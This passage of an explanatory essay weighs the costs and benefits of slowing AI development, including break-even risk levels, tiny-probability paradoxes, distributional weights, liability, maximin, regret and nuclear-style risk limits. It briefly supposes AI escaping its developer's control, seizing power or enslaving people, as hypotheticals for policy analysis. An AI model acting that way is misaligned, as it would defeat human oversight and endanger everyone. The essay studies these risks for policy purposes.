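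But the theorem is about losses that can grow without limit, whereas extinction is a single outcome. If only people now alive count, and each life is worth $10 million as before, extinction costs $80,000 trillion. The expected loss is that sum multiplied by the probability of extinction, so it is always finite. Uncertainty about the probability doesn't create a fat tail either, because an average of probabilities can't exceed 100 percent. The ordinary break-even calculation therefore still works for present lives, and most of the disagreement is about the probability. One possible exception is an outcome worse than death, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" among the exotic disasters that deserve attention.

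### If everyone who might live counts

Suppose instead that future people count as much as present ones. If eight billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity survives for another million years, 80 trillion people will live in that time, 10,000 times the number alive today. When only the eight billion now alive counted, a restriction costing $320 billion broke even if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 250,000. Counting future people too, it would break even at a reduction of 1 in 2.5 billion. Someone who put the chance of extinction at only one in ten million should therefore accept the restriction if it removed 0.4 percent of that risk.

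The million-year figure is a guess, and replacing it with a probability distribution can bring back the fat tail. Suppose humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI and then faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, r, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 percent. Humanity's expected lifespan, x, is then 1/r years, which is 100 years if r is 1 percent and 10,000 years if r is 0.01 percent. The probability density of x falls as 1/x², as in the earlier example. Each tenfold extension of the range of x adds about 230 years to the average, and the range has no upper limit, so the average is infinite.

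A discount rate of 3 percent would remove the problem, but many philosophers think that a death is equally bad whenever it happens.

If the future is vast, the loss L in the earlier test, (Δp − q) × L > C, can be large enough to make the cost C irrelevant, so the restriction is worthwhile if it removes more risk than it adds. This doesn't automatically favor slowing AI, because a vast future greatly raises the value both of preventing extinction and of avoiding a permanent halt that would keep humanity from most of what it could achieve.

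### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Some people would reject any calculation in which a 1 in 2.5 billion chance justifies spending $320 billion, but doing so consistently is surprisingly difficult.

If you could save a million lives for certain, a 99 percent chance of saving ten million instead would seem clearly better. You could then trade that for a chance 99 percent as large, but of saving a hundred million, and so on. Each trade would look as good as the first. After 2,000 trades, you would have given up the certainty of saving a million lives for a 1 in 540 million chance of saving an unimaginably large number.

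Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless and recommend the whole series of trades, or timid and at some point allow you to refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Otherwise, it must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Francis illustrates recklessness in *Summary* with the example of borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

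The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended the reckless answer, usually called fanaticism, in 2022. One argument for it is an objection to the main alternative, which puts an upper limit on how much value the world can contain. With such a limit, the value of saving a million people depends on how close the world already is to the limit. Before deciding whether to save anyone, you might then need to know facts that seem irrelevant, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were or whether distant galaxies are full of happy aliens.

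Other philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, which is similar to the economists' cut-off. In the 1/x² example, ignoring losses with a chance below one in a million means stopping at $1,000 trillion, which gives an average loss of $13.8 billion. A threshold of one in a billion gives $20.7 billion, and it is hard to justify either threshold. The answer also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. Someone using the one-in-a-million threshold could split a 1 percent risk of catastrophe into a million scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 100 million, and ignore them all.

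A threshold can also rule out ordinary precautions. The chance of dying on a ten-mile drive is roughly 1 in 10 million, so someone who ignored risks that small, one trip at a time, would never wear a seat belt. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to reject the main projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the case for caring about the far future holds even if people ignore small probabilities.

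Most of the argument about slowing AI doesn't depend on this dispute. If a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one, which hardly anyone would call negligible. The dispute matters to people who put the whole risk at one in ten million, and to anyone who tries to persuade them by counting trillions of future lives.

### Several catastrophes at once

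Even when every loss is finite, a restriction on AI can pass the break-even test and still be a mistake, because AI isn't the only danger that governments could pay to reduce. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show this with two catastrophes, each of which is certain to halve consumption at some future date. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35 percent of consumption both now and at that date. With risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, it would be willing to give up 40 percent to prevent one of them, so each project looks worthwhile. Total wellbeing is as follows, and higher is better:

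| Catastrophes prevented | Wellbeing |
|---|---|
| None | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Society should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. After paying for the first project, people are poorer and feel any further sacrifice more, so they would give up only 33 percent of what they have left to prevent the second catastrophe. Yet the threat of the second catastrophe makes preventing the first more valuable. Without that threat, people would pay only 33 percent to prevent the first, because they would expect to be richer at that date.

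Choosing the most worthwhile project first and then considering the rest can also go wrong. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing one catastrophe costs a third of consumption, and society would pay up to half. Preventing each of two others costs 20 percent, and society would pay up to 37.5 percent for either one. If society could afford only one project, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

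Martin and Pindyck then apply their method to rough estimates for seven real dangers. With risk aversion of 2, society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With risk aversion of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Each of the seven passes an ordinary cost-benefit test in both cases. The method also fails if the losses have too fat a tail, because the sums become infinite again.

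AI isn't on their list, but their figures suggest how much the other dangers would raise the benefit needed to justify restricting it. If governments were already paying to prevent the five dangers chosen at a risk aversion of 2, the benefit of a further policy, measured in wellbeing, would have to be at least 1.45 times its cost. That would rule out a restriction on AI that only just broke even on its own, but it would make little difference to someone who thinks the restriction is worth ten times its cost.

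The interaction matters most for policies that take a noticeable share of national income. It would hardly affect a $10 billion programme of AI safety research, but it could affect Jones's proposal to spend 8 percent of GDP a year, or a halt that permanently slowed growth. AI could also change the other risks on the list. Martin and Pindyck allow for policies that affect several catastrophes at once, and for "bonanzas", events that make people richer. A pause could delay an AI-designed vaccine against the mega-virus, or an AI that helps terrorists make the virus. The value of both the pause and the virus programme would depend on which is more likely, so governments would have to assess the two policies together.

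## Decision rules for concentrated costs and rare harms

The calculations so far add up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Economists justify this with the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if no compensation is paid.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

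Suppose a limit on AI research costs a few developers and their investors $300 billion and lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each of 340 million people, or $340 billion in all. The limit passes a cost-benefit test because a tax of $882 per person could repay the developers and investors and still leave each taxpayer $118 better off. Without the tax, the developers and investors bear nearly the whole cost and get the same small reduction in risk as everyone else.

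Actually compensating those who lose from a policy could make its costs exceed its benefits. Taxes discourage some work and investment. If that costs the economy 25 cents for every dollar raised, compensation adds $75 billion to the policy's cost, more than its $40 billion surplus. Companies would also have reason to exaggerate their losses, and a promise to pay developers for stopping dangerous research would reward them for starting it. Smaller payments might still be worthwhile if they won the companies' cooperation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government plan ahead for keeping AI companies commercially viable if it ever moves resources away from their riskiest research.

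The example assumes that the public has to buy its safety from the developers. If people had a right to be safe, the developers would have to buy permission from them. Who has to pay makes little difference when the risk is small. With the wellbeing figures used earlier for risk aversion of 2, a person would permanently give up 5.7 percent of their consumption to remove a 1 percent risk of immediate death, and would want 6.5 percent more to accept one. For a 10 percent risk, they would give up 37.5 percent to remove it but would want their consumption tripled to accept it. No amount of money would persuade them to accept a risk above about 14 percent.

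### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

Distributional weights are another way to account for who pays. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so analysts can give the poor person's dollar more weight. With logarithmic utility, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the average income as for someone with the average, and a third as much for someone with three times the average.

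If the limit cost investors $400 billion, it would fail the unweighted test. But if those investors earned three times the average income, their loss would count as only $133 billion and the limit would pass. Weights can also make a limit fail. If it cost $200 billion, it would pass the unweighted test, but if the whole loss fell on people with half the average income, who would have used new AI models for cheap medical and legal advice, it would count as $400 billion and the limit would fail. Weights therefore favour a slowdown whose cost stays with shareholders over a long halt that keeps better services from poorer users.

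The $340 billion benefit needs no further weighting, because valuing every life at $10 million already gives the poor extra weight. Poorer people would pay less than $1,000 for the same reduction in risk, and richer people would pay more.

### Why the losers make more noise

If five developers shared the $300 billion cost equally, each would lose $60 billion. Raising the chance of defeating the limit by one percentage point would be worth $600 million to each of them, so they would have reason to spend heavily on lobbying. A citizen who stands to gain $1,000 from the limit has almost no chance of changing the outcome alone, and little reason to try. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in 1965.

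Future users of AI, who would lose from a delay, are just as scattered. But developers want to sell to them, so developers that lobby against a delay are partly arguing for the users' interests. No industry of similar size makes money from preventing a catastrophe.

The politics of AI fits Olson's theory only partly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a slowdown, and American voters have passed most of the ballot measures against data centres. Companies can also gain from regulation if they shape it to hurt their rivals more than themselves.

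### When developers don't believe in the danger

Economists usually recommend taxing activities that harm other people. A factory that pays for the damage its smoke does will cut its pollution wherever that costs less than the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain why such a tax works less well when an AI developer and the regulator disagree about the risk.

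Suppose a new AI product would earn its developer $10 billion but might do $200 billion of harm to other people. The regulator puts the chance of that harm at 10 percent, and the developer puts it at 1 percent. If the developer has to pay for any harm after it happens, it expects to pay $2 billion, so it releases the product even though the regulator expects $20 billion of harm.

The regulator could stop this release by charging the $20 billion in advance. But the best choice is often a trial with a limited number of users, and an optimistic developer will want too large a trial because it underestimates the harm and expects good results. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more than pessimists. Only the developer knows what it believes, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

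Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set the size of the trial, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. This works whatever the developer believes. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

The model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, so it can't show what happens when those beliefs are wrong. The paper's conclusion has also changed since an earlier version, in which Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough and favoured combining tests with liability.

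The proposal works better for fraud and manipulation than for a loss of control. In the model, harm to others grows with the number of users, and the regulator can end it by withdrawing the product. If a release is irreversible, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator has to approve or forbid the product based on what it already believes. A trial with customers also comes too late if the danger arises inside the company, while an AI is helping to build its successor.

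### Three policies and two worlds

All of this assumes that the regulator can estimate the risk, but several other decision rules need only very rough probabilities or none. To compare them, suppose that AI is either benign or dangerous, and that a government can choose full speed, pacing or a long halt. The first two columns of figures are invented and scaled so that the loss from full speed is 100 if AI is dangerous.

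| | Loss if AI is benign | Loss if AI is dangerous | Expected loss at a 1% chance of danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 65 |
| Pacing | 3 | 60 | 3.6 | 25 |
| Long halt | 30 | 35 | 30.1 | 30 |

If p is the chance of danger, the expected losses are 100p for full speed, 3 + 57p for pacing and 30 + 5p for the halt. A government that minimises expected loss would therefore choose full speed when p is below about 7 percent, pacing when it is between about 7 and 52 percent, and the halt when it is higher.

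The main objection to expected value is that it needs a probability nobody can measure. In this example, expected value favors full speed if we use the median of the AI researchers' answers, 5 percent, but pacing if we use the mean of those same answers, 16.2 percent.

The thresholds also depend on the invented losses. The $21 trillion cost of delay is about 0.6 percent of the $3,400 trillion cost of catastrophe. If the loss from pacing when AI is benign were set at 0.6 instead of 3 to match that ratio, pacing would be better than full speed at any risk above 1.5 percent.

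### Avoiding the worst case

A government could instead choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The worst losses are 100 for full speed, 60 for pacing and 35 for the halt, so it would choose the halt.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), law professor Cass Sunstein argued that governments should take precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons: people often fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. Only the third is a reason to replace expected value with another decision rule, since the first two are reasons to apply it more carefully.

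The economist Frank Knight distinguished this third situation from ordinary risk in 1921, and economists now call it Knightian uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Decisions about AI may meet the first and third conditions, but many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth AI could bring. If they had almost nothing to lose by stopping its development, they would hardly need maximin to justify stopping.

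Maximin also ignores how much it costs to improve the worst case. If the halt's loss in the dangerous world were 59 instead of 35, a government following the rule would still choose it over pacing, even though the halt costs ten times as much if AI is benign. Sunstein adds that a country that tried to eliminate every possible catastrophe this way could spend all its money on the first few and have none left for more likely dangers. The rule may also give no answer. If a halt could lead to a pandemic that kills everyone and that better AI would have prevented, both policies have the same worst case.

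The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply the rule only to realistic threats. That is sensible, but deciding which threats are realistic again requires a rough judgment of probability, which is what people disagree about with AI.

Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

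The precautionary principle in international law is milder than maximin. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applying this principle to AI still requires judging whether a slowdown is cost-effective.

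### Regret and equal odds

Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss any of the policies would have produced in the same world. If AI is dangerous, the halt has the smallest loss, 35, so full speed has a regret of 65 and pacing has a regret of 25. If AI is benign, the smallest loss is 0, so the halt has a regret of 30. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is pacing.

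This rule often leads to compromises, but its recommendation can change when someone proposes an option that the government doesn't choose. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban, with a loss of 60 if AI is benign and 20 if it is dangerous. The best result in the dangerous world is now 20, so pacing's largest regret rises from 25 to 40. The halt's stays at 30, and the ban's is 60, so under this rule the government should switch from pacing to the halt. Activists could exploit this by proposing extreme policies they don't expect to win. The rule also ignores likelihood, so among the original options it would recommend pacing even if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

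Treating every possibility as equally likely is no better, because the result depends on how analysts divide up the possibilities, even when the facts about AI stay the same. If the safe and dangerous worlds each get 50 percent, pacing has the lower expected loss, at 31.5 against 32.5 for the halt. But if analysts split the dangerous world into one where AI seizes power and one where it helps terrorists, danger gets two thirds of the probability, and the halt has the lower expected loss, at 33 against 41 for pacing.

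### Keeping options open

These rules treat the decision as final, but a government that starts with pacing can reverse the policy later. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, compares precautions to financial options. An investor may buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today, because mining might become cheaper. Similarly, regulators should be willing to pay something to stay flexible when a loss would be irreversible and they expect to learn more about it.

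Suppose a period of pacing costs 3 and reveals whether AI is dangerous. If AI is benign, the government returns to full speed and the total loss is 3. If AI is dangerous, the government imposes the halt and the total loss is 38. The expected loss is therefore 3 + 35p, where p is the probability that AI is dangerous. Pacing beats full speed when p is above 4.6 percent, compared with 7 percent if the government learns nothing.

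A slowdown can also be hard to reverse. If there is a 10 percent chance that pacing turns into the long halt regardless of the evidence, the threshold rises from 4.6 to 8.8 percent. Patients who die waiting for a cure can't benefit if the government later ends the slowdown, and the United States might not regain a lost lead over China. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. Option value therefore supports a slowdown only if people will learn something useful from it and if ending it is easier than undoing the harm it guards against. An automatic end date makes a slowdown easier to end, but it doesn't help people learn from it.

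Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, in which some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from losing money. This may explain why many people resist putting a price on human extinction, but he says this meaning doesn't point to any particular policy.

### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

Some regulators set a maximum risk and make companies stay below it. Since 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal has been that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly in an accident. That added risk is about 1 in 2 million a year.

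Applied to AI, the same limit would be extremely strict. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about a hundred times the limit. The 1 percent a month that the AI Futures Project used as an example for each company is more than 200,000 times the limit. The nuclear goal protects the neighbours of one plant, so a limit on a danger to everyone should presumably be stricter still.

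Aviation and nuclear regulators can estimate risks this small because they have data on how parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk limits are the most direct link between danger and its effect on society. It adds that they are hard to apply to AI, which lacks historical data and may fail in new ways. Most developers have instead set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly pathogen. These are easier to test but don't account for how people would use the model.

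Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in 2024 how to set such limits. The experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risk were lacking and that companies might underestimate it to stay below the limit. They wanted limits that outsiders could verify and that neither companies nor governments set alone, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular number.

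A fixed limit on risk also leaves out the benefits people would give up. Suppose an AI model would cure cancer but carried a 1 in a million risk of killing everyone. The expected number of American deaths would be 340, while cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 2 million would still have to refuse the model.

### Making developers pay for accidents

Governments can also leave the decision to developers and make them pay for any harm they cause. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. American law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way.

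Liability doesn't require an official estimate of the risk, and it rewards any precaution that works. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but its expected payment is at most $10 billion. If the harm were human extinction, there would be no courts to enforce liability.

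As a partial remedy, Weil has proposed charging developers extra for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The developer would owe about $1 billion more. This would punish dangerous behaviour while someone can still collect damages, but the court would have to estimate that 1 in 1,000 chance, which is the same problem a regulator has.

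Compulsory insurance would help with overconfident developers, because the premium would reflect the insurer's view of the risk. But insurers charge only for losses they would have to cover, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident at around $16 billion, a small fraction of what Fukushima cost. Liability and insurance are therefore more useful against ordinary AI accidents than against the catastrophes that slowing AI is meant to prevent.

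### What American agencies have to do

US agencies regularly face important benefits that they can't put a figure on. For these cases, the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, recommends a break-even analysis.

The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023. Its revision lowered the rate for discounting future benefits and gave more weight to effects on different groups and on other countries, according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* gives the new rate as 2 percent and notes that the revision recommended distributional weights. The Trump administration withdrew the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3 and 7 percent and focuses on effects on Americans.

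The return to the 2003 version makes an AI slowdown harder to justify, because counting only American lives instead of everyone's raises the break-even for the earlier $320 billion restriction from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 11,000.

Higher discount rates may favor restricting AI, although they count against climate regulation, whose costs come much earlier than its benefits. An AI catastrophe might come within a few years, while the growth lost to a permanent restriction would continue for generations. If the catastrophe would come soon enough to need no discounting, a restriction that permanently costs $320 billion a year breaks even with about a 1 in 210 chance of preventing it at a discount rate of 2 percent, 1 in 320 at 3 percent and 1 in 740 at 7 percent.

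The budget office has separate guidance for government spending, such as grants for safety research. It revised that guidance in a similar way in 2023 and had not withdrawn the revision when Robinson wrote *Guidance Is Not Enough*. At that point, officials would have used one method to assess a research grant and another to assess a limit on AI training.

Break-even analysis can settle a question when every estimate of the benefit is on the same side of the cost. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, so the agency should go ahead without knowing more. Estimates of what slowing AI is worth run from millions of dollars to many trillions, so they fall on both sides of the cost. In that case, a break-even figure can clarify what people need to argue about, but it can't settle the argument.

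The 2003 version also suggests that an agency short of data might delay its decision, but warns that delay has costs too. For AI, delaying the decision means development continues at full speed.

Graham and Noe (2026) point out in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* that presidents of both parties have supported this kind of analysis. But it applies to rules that agencies write, so Congress could pass Amodei's waiting period without any analysis.

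### Measures that are cheap on most views

Since the rules disagree, it makes sense to look for measures that do well under several of them. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the plan from the policy institute IFP, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harms. They recommend only steps that pass five tests. Each step should:

- target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm
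- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

One of their proposals would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Over ten years, that $840 million would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 4 million. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent should support the spending if it would remove one part in 15,000 of that risk. If they put the whole risk at one in ten million instead, they would need other reasons to support it, such as better protection against cyberattacks.

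Another proposal is to develop ways for countries to check how their rivals use AI chips without seeing their secrets. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Without such technology, Fist and colleagues warn, a government that wanted to limit only the most dangerous research might have to stop all AI research. Funding this work now is like buying an option, because it makes a careful slowdown possible later without committing anyone to one.

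Suppose this kind of preparation causes a loss of 0.1 on the invented table's scale if AI is benign, and cuts the loss to 90 if AI is dangerous. Preparation would then have the lowest expected loss when the chance of danger is between about 1 and 9 percent. That range includes the AI researchers' median, at which full speed was the best choice without this option.

But preparation alone would have a maximum regret of 55, higher than that of either pacing or the halt. Preparatory measures are "low-regret" only in that they waste little if AI turns out to be safe. If AI is dangerous, most of their value depends on a government using them to slow down in time.
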